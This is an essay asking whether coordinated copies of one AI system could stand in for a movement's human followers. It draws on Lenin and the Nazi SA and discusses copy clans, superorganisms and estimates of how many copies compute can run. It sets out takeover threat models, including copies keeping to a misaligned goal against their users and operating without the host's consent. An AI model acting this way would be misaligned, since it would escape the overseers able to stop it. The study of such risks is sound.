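# Could many copies of one AI system replace a movement's human followers?

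## What followers do for a movement, and what a copy of an AI system is

A political movement needs followers to do its work, stay with it when staying is hard or risky, and spread its message to outsiders. A leader without followers poses little threat, because the authorities can ignore or arrest him with few consequences. Followers also limit the leaders they serve, because they can refuse an order, go home or talk to the police.

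AI puts this old dependence on followers in doubt, since developers can run many copies of one AI system at the same time and have them work together. A misaligned system (one pursuing aims its developers never intended) that sought power would seem to need human followers, and so would a small human faction that sought power with the system at its disposal. Whether thousands of coordinated copies could replace those followers depends on what followers supply and what a copy is.

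### Labour, loyalty and reach

The Russian workers' movement around 1900 helps show what followers supply, because its organisers argued in print about what they lacked. In his 1902 pamphlet *What Is To Be Done?*, Lenin tried to explain why the police kept breaking up the socialist groups he belonged to. He quoted at length from a contributor to a rival journal, who signed himself B-v and listed shortages of leaflets, illegal literature, speakers for the workers' study circles, and money.

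Followers supply a movement with labour, but only in the hours they have free. B-v pointed out that a man who worked eleven and a half hours a day in a factory could do little for the cause beyond talking to his workmates. A very small number of intellectuals therefore had to write leaflets, reproduce and deliver illegal literature, and organise, even though the movement had plenty of supporters.

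Loyalty is commitment that holds even when it requires sacrifice. Lenin credited ordinary workers with enormous energy and self-sacrifice in strikes and in street battles with police and troops. B-v estimated that a young agitator in St Petersburg lasted perhaps four to six months before the arrests came, which often broke up the whole group. The police also planted spies and provocateurs, and left a few known members free so that a new circle would form around them. Under such conditions, one unreliable member can cause a movement to lose all the others. Loyalty can also fail when followers turn on their own leader, as parts of the Nazi stormtroopers (the SA) did with Hitler.

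Reach is contact with the wider public. Lenin observed that a strike could remain a secret to most Russian workers because the government cut off communication with the strikers, so somebody had to carry the news out. He also wanted helpers in the postal service, on the railways, in customs and even in the police, who could each help in small ways through the jobs they already had. Reach therefore includes access to particular places as well as the size of an audience, and distributing more leaflets does not replace that access.

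### Cadres, sympathisers and voters

These functions need not come from the same people. A cadre is a committed, trained member who organises others for a movement. A sympathiser wishes the movement well and may help now and then, while a voter may do nothing for it beyond casting a ballot. Lenin described a factory inspector who passed information to the socialists and complained that he never learned whether it had reached anyone who could use it. The inspector was a useful sympathiser, but much of his help was wasted because the movement lacked cadres. Lenin wrote, "There are no people — yet there is a mass of people," meaning that many Russians were discontented but there were few organisers who could give them something to do.

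Lenin's opponents drew a different lesson from the arrests. A writer in the journal *Svoboda* argued that the police could easily wipe out a dozen wise men, but that nobody could destroy a mass organisation. Lenin answered that a dozen trained people were harder to catch than a hundred untrained ones, because a mass organisation could not keep secrets. He held that no movement can last without a stable group of leaders to maintain continuity, and that the need for this group grows as more people join. He wanted the group to consist mainly of professional revolutionaries. In a police state, he argued, restricting membership more strictly to such people would make the group harder to destroy and allow more outsiders to take part safely in the movement's other work. He estimated that training a professional took years, so each arrest was a serious loss.

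The sociologist Philip Selznick later built a more general account on the communist parties that came out of this tradition. As Blumer summarised it in *Review of The Organizational Weapon* (1952), the leadership of a "combat party" indoctrinated, trained and disciplined its members to make them reliable agents. The party insulated them psychologically and forbade them to dispute its aims. It then placed small concealed cadres inside trade unions, veterans' organisations and youth groups, where they worked their way into office. Tucker (1981), in *Lenin's Bolshevism*, notes that some readers have seen Lenin's own treatise as essentially a plan for such an organisational weapon. Blumer admired the book, but his one complaint was that Selznick paid too little attention to the many cases in which these tactics failed. Selznick's account is therefore more useful as a list of what a leadership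 must do to make a body of people act as one than as a recipe that works.

Much of that effort went into making people alike and keeping them so, and copies seem to need less of it. Theorists use the term "copy clan" for a group of identical or nearly identical minds that are assumed to share a goal. But Lenin never thought that cadres were enough. In the same pamphlet he wrote that average workers were "alone capable" of determining the outcome of the movement. If he was right, a movement with a perfect substitute for its cadres would still need a mass following. On Selznick's account, the requirement is somewhat lighter because a party that aims at key positions in existing organisations has less need to win over the public at large, but it still has to get people into those positions.

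A movement's power base is the people and resources it can count on without the permission of those it challenges. Lenin quarrelled with some of his rivals over rules they had drafted for a workers' organisation, which called for a central fund in each factory, regular subscriptions and a monthly financial account. He called the scheme a paradise for the police, who could find the fund, confiscate it and arrest the best people. He preferred to sell coupons worth a kopek or two and print the accounts in code in an illegal paper. Money that an opponent can quickly confiscate adds very little to a power base, and the same is true of the computers that copies of an AI system run on.

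### What a copy is

An AI system such as Anthropic's Claude relies on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the system predicts text well. The weights store all the knowledge the system can use without looking anything up. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes this knowledge as an unintended side effect of learning to predict text. Everyone who runs the same weights runs the same model. Answering a question does not normally change the weights, so a company can run one copy of the model or ten thousand from the same file.

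Each of those runs is a copy, or instance, which is a running process with its own instructions, task and context. The context is everything the copy has been told, read and done in its current run. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and distinguishes it from the mass of text the model was trained on. A human follower holds convictions and memories in one head, whereas copies all share the tendencies that training produced but each has its own memories.

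Nothing passes from one context to another unless somebody provides a channel. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which one running copy, the lead, starts others and assigns them work. (They run the lead's model by default, but a user may choose a different one, so a team is not always a set of copies.) A new member loads the project's standing files and receives a starting prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation history. To pass on information, a member has to write a message to another member's mailbox, which is a file on disk, or leave a note in a shared task list. If the computer fails to write the mailbox file, the message does not arrive.

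"Copying" an AI system can mean several things. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on individuation and liability, describes a hypothetical agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and discusses whether the result is one agent or seventeen. It also considers what gets copied: the weights alone, the weights and the standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. The choice matters a good deal for a political movement. A copy made from the weights alone has the same general tendencies as the original but doesn't have any information about the plan. A copy that includes the instructions also has its orders. If the conversation is copied too, the new instance starts with everything in the original's context at that point, and the two then accumulate different experience.

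*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject, though instances that share information might form a larger whole. The paper is about the moral standing of AI systems, but counting each running instance as one copy also suits the political question, because an outsider can instruct, mislead or stop each one separately.

The outsider best placed to do so is the host, meaning whoever controls the computers the copies run on and can stop them. In Anthropic's team feature, the user has much of this power. He can open any member's transcript, send it new instructions, or stop it by pressing a single key. A member can decline the lead's request to shut down and give its reasons, but it can't refuse when the user presses the key. In one operating mode, a separate program also reviews each message between members and blocks some before delivery. The company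 whose servers run the model can cut off all the copies at once, without having to find them first, as the police had to find Lenin's study circle.

### Same weights, opposite sides

Copies of one AI system can quickly come to act differently. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in the company's San Francisco office, where 69 employees each got an AI agent to buy and sell belongings for them. Each agent's instructions came from a short interview with its employee, and no human intervened once trading began. In one version of the market, every agent ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. One agent there, buying for an employee who had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, posted that it wanted a bicycle. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The buyer pleaded poverty, pointed to the bike's condition and proposed $55. The seller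 suggested $65, and they agreed on that price. Within five messages, two copies of one model had taken opposite sides in a negotiation, only because they worked for different people and had different instructions.

In this market, a copy's context determined whose side it was on, but its weights had more to do with how well it served that side. In a parallel run, Anthropic assigned some agents a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku represented the same seller in that run and sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across the items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

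This was a pilot with volunteers from one company and little at stake, and the copies had no evident reason to put one another's interests ahead of those of the people they represented. If training had given the model a strong aim that outranked a copy's instructions, the two traders might have behaved quite differently. Still, the bicycle deal shows that copies with the same weights don't automatically take the same side. A government could, for example, run copies of the same model that a rebel faction relied on.

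### Two settings and a test

Copies might stand in for followers in two settings. In the first, the copies serve the AI system's own aims, and loyalty means that each copy keeps to those aims even when its users instruct it otherwise. The host is normally an opponent who would stop the copies if he understood what they were doing. In the second, the copies serve a human leader, and loyalty means obeying that person even when his orders conflict with the developer's safety training or the law. The host may then be a company that rents out its computers, or the leader himself.

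A human leader's attempt to seize power using AI copies can also lead to a takeover by the copies. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about small groups using AI to seize power, argued that a human who attempted such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power on their own behalf. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and cannot easily use humans to keep it under control. A leader who has replaced his followers with copies may also have removed everyone who could have warned him about them. The two cases are still worth separating, because evidence that copies obey a human leader well would make a takeover by the AI less worrying but a human coup more worrying.

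Substitution, in either setting, means that copies supply all of a movement's labour, loyalty and reach without the host's consent. A thousand copies that write software for a company that pays for them and can switch them off supply labour, but with the host's permission. A chatbot that wins over voters has reach, but only while its operator keeps it running. If a faction owns the machines, it is the host and consents from the start, so the copies must instead operate without the consent of whoever could seize the building or cut off the electricity, usually a government.

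Copies that fail this test could still be dangerous. A plotter who already commands an army may need hardly any reach, so copies that supply only labour could still help him do great harm. But a challenger whose copies fail the test still depends on some people, who might refuse, or on a host, who might shut the copies down.

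## The SA, 1921–1934: what stormtroopers supplied and why they revolted

The Nazi Party had its own uniformed force, the Sturmabteilung ("storm division") or SA, whose members Germans called stormtroopers or Brownshirts. For more than a decade they gave Hitler labour, loyalty and reach, but he often struggled to control them. Stormtroopers in Berlin mutinied against the party leadership in 1930 and 1931, and in 1934 Hitler ordered the killing of the SA's commanders.

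### From guarding meetings to fighting in the streets

The SA began as a guard for Nazi Party meetings. In February 1920, hecklers tried to shout Hitler down at a mass meeting in a Munich beer hall, and some of his old army companions drove them out with rubber truncheons. The party then kept a permanent squad for this work. In August 1921 Hitler named it the "Gymnastic and Sports Division", perhaps to avoid trouble with the government. It became the SA that autumn, and in November a small group of its men won a brawl with communists and other opponents at another of his speeches.

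The stormtroopers' work soon grew. They guarded Nazi meetings, broke up those of other parties, handed out leaflets, recruited members and marched through towns to make the party look strong. They fought communists and Social Democrats, who had their own paramilitary forces, and attacked Jews and Jewish-owned shops. Daniel Siemens's *Stormtroopers* (2017) is the fullest recent history of the SA. According to Evans's review, *Men He Could Trust* (2018), Siemens argues that the violence, however extreme, was political because the men chose particular targets and occasions.

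In November 1923 the SA took part in the Beer Hall Putsch, Hitler's failed attempt to seize power in Munich. While in prison for the putsch, Hitler decided that the party should seek power through elections. After his release he wanted the SA for political work, and he distrusted Ernst Röhm, a former army captain who had obtained weapons for it and still favoured a violent seizure of power. Röhm left politics in 1925. According to Evans, Hitler banned the SA from speaking or writing about politics, or even talking to the press, and put Franz Pfeffer von Salomon in charge of a more centralised organisation. Many SA officers still believed they were building a future army, and this disagreement about the SA's purpose lay behind both later breaks.

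The stormtroopers' labour was cheap. They had to buy their own uniforms and badges, and the SA made money on the sales. They also came under pressure to smoke Storm cigarettes, whose manufacturer gave the SA a share of the income. The early recruits were mainly students and middle-class men. As unemployment climbed to 35 percent or more by 1932, young working-class men joined in growing numbers, and in some cities the SA found them jobs. Evans writes that many saw membership as a kind of insurance, because they expected jobs and money once the Nazis came to power. Some of their loyalty therefore depended on rewards that Hitler could deliver only after he won power.

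Money was only part of the SA's attraction. Gallo, another reviewer of Siemens's book, emphasises that it offered members a place in a community and a chance to assert themselves as individuals. Siemens places the SA halfway between a military hierarchy and a social movement, combining rigid structure with restless activism. An organisation like that attracts men who will take risks but are likely to resent an order to stay quiet.

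Recruits kept joining the SA despite the risks. Street brawls killed 143 stormtroopers between 1930 and 1932. In 1931 alone, political clashes injured or killed more than 8,000 paramilitaries of all parties, including 4,699 from the SA.

Contemporaries doubted how deep the stormtroopers' loyalty went, and joked about "beefsteak" stormtroopers who were brown on the outside and red in the middle. Rudolf Diels, the first head of the Gestapo (the secret police), estimated that former communists made up 70 percent of new recruits in Berlin in 1933. Siemens puts them at 1 or 2 percent of the whole SA, and thinks a number of them joined for their own protection after the Nazis took power. Diels's estimate covers one city's recruits in one year, so the figures don't strictly conflict, but Siemens's is the better guide to the SA as a whole.

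### How many stormtroopers there were

The SA had about 100,000 men in early 1931, roughly 400,000 a year later, and more than three million by the beginning of 1934. Gallo gives nearly four million for April 1934, and Evans more than four million at the peak. These figures differ mostly because they refer to different months, and the SA was growing very rapidly.

Some accounts give the SA two million men when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, but Evans describes it as "more than a million strong" in the weeks that followed. The lower figure is easier to believe. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) puts the entire Nazi Party at 850,000 members at the time. Although a man could join the SA without joining the party, two million stormtroopers would have been more than twice the party's membership.

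Much of the later growth also came from men who had done nothing to bring Hitler to power. After January 1933 the SA enrolled hundreds of thousands of men from sports clubs and the Steel Helmets, a conservative veterans' organisation. The force that helped him win office was therefore far smaller than the four million historians often cite.

The SA was still much larger than the army, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 men. In 1932 the army ran a war game of a civil war and concluded that the SA had a good chance of winning. Satyanath and colleagues link this conclusion to the army leadership's decision that December to seek a compromise with the Nazi party's moderates. They describe the decision as one of the first steps in the accommodation that brought the Nazis into government. Without starting a civil war, the SA had given Hitler a power base that the state could no longer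 safely suppress.

After Hitler became chancellor, the government enrolled stormtroopers as auxiliary police. They imprisoned about 100,000 people, mostly communists and Social Democrats, in improvised concentration camps and tortured hundreds of them to death. The camps were so chaotic and corrupt that the government soon put the SS (Schutzstaffel) in charge of them. The SS, led by Heinrich Himmler, had begun as Hitler's bodyguard and was much smaller and more disciplined than the SA.

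### Where the party's reach came from

Before 1933 the Nazis had little access to the mass media. Radio mostly supported the government, the authorities sometimes banned Nazi newspapers, and the party's national paper sold poorly. Eugen Hadamovsky, a Nazi broadcasting official, later wrote that Hitler had been forced to reach people directly, through ever larger rallies. If Hadamovsky was right, the rallies where Hitler spoke should have won votes.

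Selb and Munzert (2018) tested this in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*. They recorded the date and place of 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, and estimated total attendance at no less than 4.5 million. They then compared election results in 1,000 German counties and boroughs, counting a place as visited if its centre lay within ten kilometres of an appearance.

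A direct comparison of visited and unvisited places would mislead, because Hitler did not choose his stops at random. He favoured populous areas and, once he began to travel by aeroplane in 1932, places near an airfield. So Selb and Munzert first estimated how likely each county was to receive a visit, using its number of voters, its distance from an airfield, the previous Nazi vote, earlier visits, speeches by the propagandist Joseph Goebbels and several other factors. They paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and left out close neighbours, whose residents might have travelled to hear him. For each pair of elections they then calculated:

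effect of a visit = (average change in the Nazi vote in visited counties) − (average change in their unvisited partners)

For example, if the Nazi vote rose by ten percentage points in the visited counties and by nine in their partners, the estimated effect of a visit would be one point. This method removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the visits.

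Most of the estimates fell within one percentage point of zero, as a share of eligible voters, and hardly any were statistically distinguishable from zero. Only the presidential runoff of April 1932 showed a clear gain. Hindenburg, the incumbent president, had restricted campaigning to the last six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. Hitler still lost, though his vote rose by more than two million between the two rounds, and his appearances accounted for only some of that increase.

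The SA may have lowered turnout in visited places. Between the elections of 1928 and 1930, turnout there fell by 2.4 points relative to their partners. The Nazi share of eligible voters hardly moved, while the communist share tended to fall. Selb and Munzert think this fits other historians' evidence that Nazis used violence around their campaign events to intimidate opponents. The pattern disappeared in later elections, perhaps because the party had by then restrained the SA somewhat. The intimidation explanation is a guess from county totals, since nobody knows which voters stayed at home or why.

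The study measures what Hitler's presence added to everything else the party was doing in a place, so it does not show that Nazi campaigning as a whole was useless. It could also miss any effect of the speeches that spread evenly across the country, though Selb and Munzert doubt that there was much of one, given the hostile press. They add that speeches may have helped to raise money or attract members. Even so, the result shows the risk of inferring the power of the speeches from the party's rise at the polls. The historian Ian Kershaw, whom they quote, observed that studies of propaganda have generally assumed that Nazi propaganda succeeded.

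Speakers less famous than Hitler may have mattered more. Selb and Munzert cite an earlier study by Ohr, which found that the Nazi vote in communities in Hesse grew more where the party held more local events. Hitler did not appear in any of these communities during the period. But the party may have held more events where its support was already growing, so the correlation does not prove that the events won votes.

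Satyanath and colleagues looked at a different route, through clubs and associations. They found usable city directories from the 1920s for 229 German towns and cities and counted 22,127 associations in them, including choirs, gymnastics clubs, animal breeders' societies and veterans' groups, but no political or religious bodies. They then compared the number of associations per 1,000 inhabitants with the rate at which people joined the Nazi Party between 1925 and January 1933, using a sample of surviving membership cards.

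The party grew faster in towns that had more clubs. Where the number of clubs per head was one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how much towns differ), people joined the party at least 15 percent faster. In towns with more clubs per head than the median, about 35 people per 1,000 joined over the period, compared with about 28 in towns below it. Party membership in turn predicted the Nazi vote.

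Clubs may not have caused the difference. Catholics and industrial workers formed fewer clubs and were also slower to join the Nazis, so Satyanath and colleagues controlled for both groups and for town size. To rule out the possibility that sociable towns had always leaned towards nationalism, they also used records from the 1860s, and found that towns with many clubs then had faster Nazi recruitment sixty years later. Many of those early clubs grew out of the democratic revolution of 1848, whose supporters had very little in common with Hitler. This makes it more convincing that clubs sped up Nazi recruitment, although historical data of this kind cannot prove it.

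Cases from individual towns also show how members' social ties helped the party grow. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members. Another recruit had thought of the Nazis as a group of criminals until he learned that a colleague he respected was one of their local leaders. Among Nazis who lived in towns without a party branch, those with four or more ties to local associations were 18 times more likely to found one than those with none.

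Satyanath and colleagues found no link between the density of clubs and associations and entry into the Nazi party in German states with more stable governments. Where there was a link, it was strongest while the party was still small. Members whom their neighbours respected seem to have been most valuable where confidence in the government was already weak, and early on, when few people would have listened to a Nazi they did not know.

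Neither study measured how many people the SA's marches and leaflets won over. But together they suggest that the party's reach depended less on Hitler's speeches than most accounts imply, and a good deal on people whom others already trusted. Copies of an AI system would have to earn that trust some other way.

### The Berlin revolts of 1930 and 1931

Walter Stennes commanded the SA in Berlin and much of eastern Germany. He and his men saw themselves as the vanguard of a revolution against Germany's democracy, the Weimar Republic. They resented Hitler's policy of taking power legally and his order to stop attacking communists and Jews in the streets, and they mocked him as "Adolf Legalité". Stennes also complained that favouritism decided promotions and that the party paid his men too little.

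In July 1930 Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, the national parliament, and called an election for 14 September. The party needed the SA for the campaign, which gave Stennes some leverage. The SA drew up seven demands. It wanted a fixed share of party funds, its own administration, and an end to the power that the Gauleiters, the party's regional leaders, had over stormtroopers. Some demands were political, including a denunciation of Catholicism, which would have been awkward just before an election in a country with many Catholic voters. Stennes also wanted three safe places on the party's list of Reichstag candidates.

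When Pfeffer, the SA's supreme commander, brought Hitler the demands, Hitler refused them, called him a mutineer and told him to get lost. By late August Pfeffer had resigned. On 7 August Stennes met Goebbels, the Gauleiter of Berlin, and threatened a "palace revolution". He said he would resign and take 80 percent of the Berlin SA with him, some 15,000 men. He travelled to Munich to put his case to Hitler, who would not see him. On 27 August Stennes repeated his threats to Goebbels, but Hitler still did not take them seriously.

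On 30 August, two weeks before the election, Goebbels was to speak at the Sportpalast, a large Berlin arena. The SA refused to guard the meeting and held a parade elsewhere in the city. Goebbels turned to the SS, whose men protected the speech and then the party's regional office. Stormtroopers attacked the office, injured the SS guards and wrecked the rooms.

Hitler was at the Wagner festival in Bayreuth when he heard, and he left at once for Berlin. The next day he spoke to Stennes and to groups of stormtroopers, asking whether the SA was loyal to him personally rather than arguing about seats or pay. The day after that, he told a meeting of about 2,000 stormtroopers that he was taking over as the SA's supreme leader, and they cheered. He had Stennes read out a declaration that gave the SA more money, funded by a special levy of 20 pfennigs on party dues, and he promised free lawyers for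 men arrested on duty.

This ended the first revolt. The men had apparently wanted better treatment from their leader rather than a new one. Two weeks later the Nazis won 18 percent of the vote, up from less than 3 percent in 1928, and became the second-largest party in the Reichstag. Hitler gave up very little power over the SA in the settlement, but left its purpose undecided.

Hitler had no interest in running the SA himself, so he called Röhm back from South America as its chief of staff from January 1931. Röhm soon took command of Silesia away from Stennes. Complaints about supplies continued, and Stennes reported that the SA in Breslau could not turn out for inspection in February because the men lacked footwear. That month he published articles in favour of taking power by force, which embarrassed Hitler, who had sworn in court the previous September that the party would use only legal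 means. On 20 February Hitler placed the SA under the regional party organisations, the opposite of what the rebels had demanded. Six days later Röhm forbade stormtroopers to take part in street battles.

The second revolt began over a government decree. On 28 March 1931 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning required parties to register their political meetings and subjected posters and leaflets to censorship. Hitler ordered strict compliance. Stennes refused, and on the night of 31 March his men stormed the regional office again and occupied it. They also seized the offices of *Der Angriff*, Goebbels's newspaper, and published issues supporting Stennes on 1 and 2 April.

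This time Hitler made no concessions. He told Goebbels to use whatever means were necessary, and the party called in the Berlin police, who cleared the stormtroopers from its buildings. Goebbels and Hermann Göring, another senior Nazi, expelled about 500 men from the SA in and around Berlin. They also cut off the rebels' money, which was easy because all SA funds in Berlin passed through the regional party office. The SA's earnings from cigarettes and uniforms had evidently not made its units there independent of the party. Hitler demanded in the party's newspaper that every stormtrooper choose between him and Stennes, and he gave Stennes's post to an SS man.

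Stennes had commanded many discontented men, but few of them left with him. He founded a rival organisation and recruited about 2,000 stormtroopers from Berlin and elsewhere, along with a similar number of followers of Hermann Ehrhardt, a former paramilitary leader. The stormtroopers were far fewer than the 15,000 he had threatened to take from Berlin alone, and made up only about 2 percent of the SA's national strength. A stormtrooper who left with him gave up access to party funds and whatever he hoped to gain when Hitler won. Most of the men had also made clear the year before that their quarrel was not with Hitler.

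Some evidence suggests that Brüning's government paid Stennes to divide the Nazis. If it did, the money helped aggravate an existing dispute over pay and purpose. The revolt may even have helped Hitler, because some moderates on the German right saw him act against his own radicals and gained confidence that he would keep to the law.

### Röhm, the army and the killings of 1934

The dispute returned in a more dangerous form after Hitler took power. By the summer of 1933 the stormtroopers had no opposing parties left to fight. Drunken stormtroopers attacked passers-by, and then the police who came to stop them. Many in the SA had expected the new government to break up the great landed estates or at least to find them work, and were disappointed. In July Hitler told senior Nazis that the revolution had succeeded and must now give way to "evolution". Röhm disagreed, and called for a "second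 revolution" against the conservatives who shared power with Hitler. Evans thinks Siemens gives too little weight to the SA's aimlessness in this period, which Evans considers a key reason Röhm tried to turn the SA into a people's militia.

Röhm wanted that militia to replace the army. In October 1933 he wrote to an army general that he now regarded the army only as a training school, and that the SA would fight future wars. In January 1934 he formally demanded of the defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg, that the SA become the nation's land force and that the army train men for it.

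Hitler could not easily accept, because he did not command the army, which was formally under President Hindenburg, and he needed professional officers for the larger army he planned. On 28 February he called the leaders of the army, the SA and the SS together and pressed Röhm into signing a pledge that recognised the army's supremacy. After Hitler left, Röhm said that he would not take instructions from "the ridiculous corporal", a reference to Hitler's rank in the First World War.

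Other Nazi leaders also stood to gain from Röhm's fall. Göring saw him as a rival for command of the army, and Himmler wanted independence for the SS, which was still formally part of the SA. In April Göring handed control of the Prussian Gestapo to Himmler, who put his deputy Reinhard Heydrich in charge of it. By May their staffs were exchanging lists of people to kill and bargaining over the names.

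The decisive pressure on Hitler came from outside the party. On 17 June his conservative vice-chancellor, Franz von Papen, publicly warned of a second revolution, and by his own account he privately threatened to resign. Four days later Hitler visited Hindenburg, who was old and ill. Blomberg told Hitler that the president was ready to declare martial law and hand the government to the army unless Hitler moved against the SA. Only Hindenburg had the authority to remove the regime. After months of hesitation, Hitler decided to act against the SA.

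Hitler told the SA's leaders to meet him on 30 June at Bad Wiessee, the resort where Röhm was staying. Early that morning Hitler arrived at Röhm's hotel with SS men and police and found the SA leaders still in bed. SS men arrested others as they got off their trains. In Berlin, Goebbels telephoned a codeword to Göring, and the execution squads set out. The killings went on for three days. The army had gone on alert beforehand and supported the operation, but it left the shooting to the SS and the Gestapo, who carried out most of the killings. On 1 July two SS officers gave Röhm a pistol and ten minutes to kill himself, and when he refused, they shot him.

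The victims included people who had nothing to do with the SA. The killers murdered General Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, and his wife. They also murdered two of Papen's associates and Gregor Strasser, a former Nazi leader who had resigned from the party in 1932. They killed Willi Schmid, a music critic, because they confused his name with someone else's.

Historians can name 85 of the dead. Many estimates put the total between 150 and 200, and some go as high as 700 to 1,000. It is also uncertain how much of the SA's leadership died. Evans writes at one point that Hitler's men arrested and executed virtually all of it, but later that the purge removed about 15 percent.

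Hitler and Goebbels told the public that they had stopped a coup by Röhm, but they had no genuine evidence of one. Himmler and Heydrich had fabricated evidence that France had paid Röhm 12 million marks to overthrow Hitler. Röhm and his officers were asleep during the supposed coup, at a place where Hitler had asked them to gather. Some stormtroopers died saying "Heil Hitler" because they believed that the SS was plotting against him.

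The conflict was real. One SA leader had told his men that they would march against the army once Hindenburg was dead, and stormtroopers had rampaged through Munich on the night before the arrests. But neither shows that the SA planned to depose Hitler. The events of 1934 were Hitler's purge of a rival organisation, so only the mutinies of 1930 and 1931 are direct evidence that the stormtroopers' loyalty failed, although Röhm's open contempt for Hitler shows that his own obedience was doubtful.

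The rank and file did not rise to defend their commanders. On 3 July the cabinet declared the killings legal as self-defence by the state, and Blomberg's officers almost unanimously approved. The SA lost more than half its members but carried on, and it later gained a reputation for loyalty to the party leadership. Hitler could risk destroying Röhm because he had other armed men. The SS had fought for him in Berlin in 1930, when it was tiny, and in 1934 he had the army and the police as well.

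### Causes of the two breaks

The Stennes revolts of 1930 and 1931 had these causes:

- The men were poor, many were unemployed, and they thought the party gave the SA too little money.
- Stennes wanted three seats in the Reichstag and promotion by merit, and Hitler refused even to meet him.
- Regional party leaders controlled the SA's funds and had authority over its men.
- The stormtroopers wanted to take power by force, while Hitler insisted on legality. His order to obey Brüning's decree set off the second revolt.
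- Brüning's government may have paid Stennes to make trouble.

The break with Röhm in 1934 had others:

- Röhm wanted the SA to replace the army, whose support Hitler needed.
- Many stormtroopers felt that victory had not brought the jobs or the social revolution they expected, and they no longer had opponents to fight.
- The SA had grown to several million men under a commander who said openly that he would not take Hitler's orders.
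- The army and the conservatives demanded action, and Hindenburg threatened martial law.
- Göring, Himmler and Heydrich expected to gain from Röhm's fall, and Himmler and Heydrich fabricated evidence against him.

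## The argument that copies need no recruiting and share one goal

Hitler had to win over his stormtroopers, find money for them and talk some of them out of mutiny, because they had joined the SA for reasons of their own. Several theorists have argued that copies of one mind would spare a challenger most of this trouble. They assume that copying a mind takes few resources, that each copy inherits the original's goal, and that minds with the same goal cooperate. Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. For instance, a faction might make many copies easily but find that they don't share its goal, or it might have loyal copies but lack the resources to run them.

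### Superorganisms and copy clans

An early version of the argument concerned copies of people. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined an emulation, software that imitates a particular human brain well enough to do that person's job. Its owner could save it at its most alert, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour, since no copy would be tired or bored. The owner could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, make the next generation from the one that learned best, and delete the rest.

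Both procedures destroy huge numbers of copies, and a copy that cared about its own survival would try to escape. Shulman therefore expected competition to favour groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion to further the group's aims. He called these groups superorganisms, by analogy with social insects. Once competition had pushed wages down to the cost of renting hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid emulations that refused to be deleted.

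A superorganism could copy one saved state billions of times to staff an army, police force and bureaucracy whose members all held the same views. Shulman suggested that there might be one copy to watch each of the other residents, and that a government could use this power to uphold a liberal constitution or to impose permanent totalitarianism. Nobody has yet built a human brain emulation, but his talk of the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), made the same argument about intelligent software in general.

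The best-known version of the argument is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* uses the same terms. Large human groups are inefficient because it is nearly impossible to get all their members to share exactly one purpose. Bostrom expected a "copy clan", a group of copies of one AI, to avoid this problem because its members would have the same goal from the start.

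Uniformity among copies does not by itself produce a single ruler. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations in which copies of the same person form a clan and trust one another more than outsiders, while the clans compete in ordinary markets. In an earlier post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson read Shulman's paper as extra support for Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, which the two had debated.

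### How many copies a training budget buys

Training a model costs far more than running one copy of it, so a developer who can afford the training can afford a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky put a number on this in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that around 2036 somebody builds an AI system able to do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Developers measure computing work in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Karnofsky took 10^30 FLOP as the cost of training the system and 10^14 FLOP per second as the cost of running one copy:

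10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adapted these figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive. He assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate, which raises the number of copies. But he also assumed that training takes fairly little computation, which lowers the number, and he thought the report's central assumptions would give an even larger population.

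The same calculation works for a smaller system. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that:

- the developer has spent 5 × 10^26 FLOP on training
- the model needs 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is about right if it uses 200 billion weights for each token and performs two operations per weight
- each copy writes a million tokens a day, or about 12 a second around the clock

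Then the training budget, if the developer spent it on running the model instead, would buy:

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 1.25 × 10^15 tokens

(1.25 × 10^15) ÷ (10^6 × 365) ≈ 3.4 million copy-years

This is about ninety times smaller than Karnofsky's figure, because the training budget is 2,000 times smaller while each copy is only about twenty times cheaper to run. The estimate depends as much on the assumed speed as on the budget. At 100,000 tokens a day, the same money buys 34 million copy-years, but each copy does a tenth of the work.

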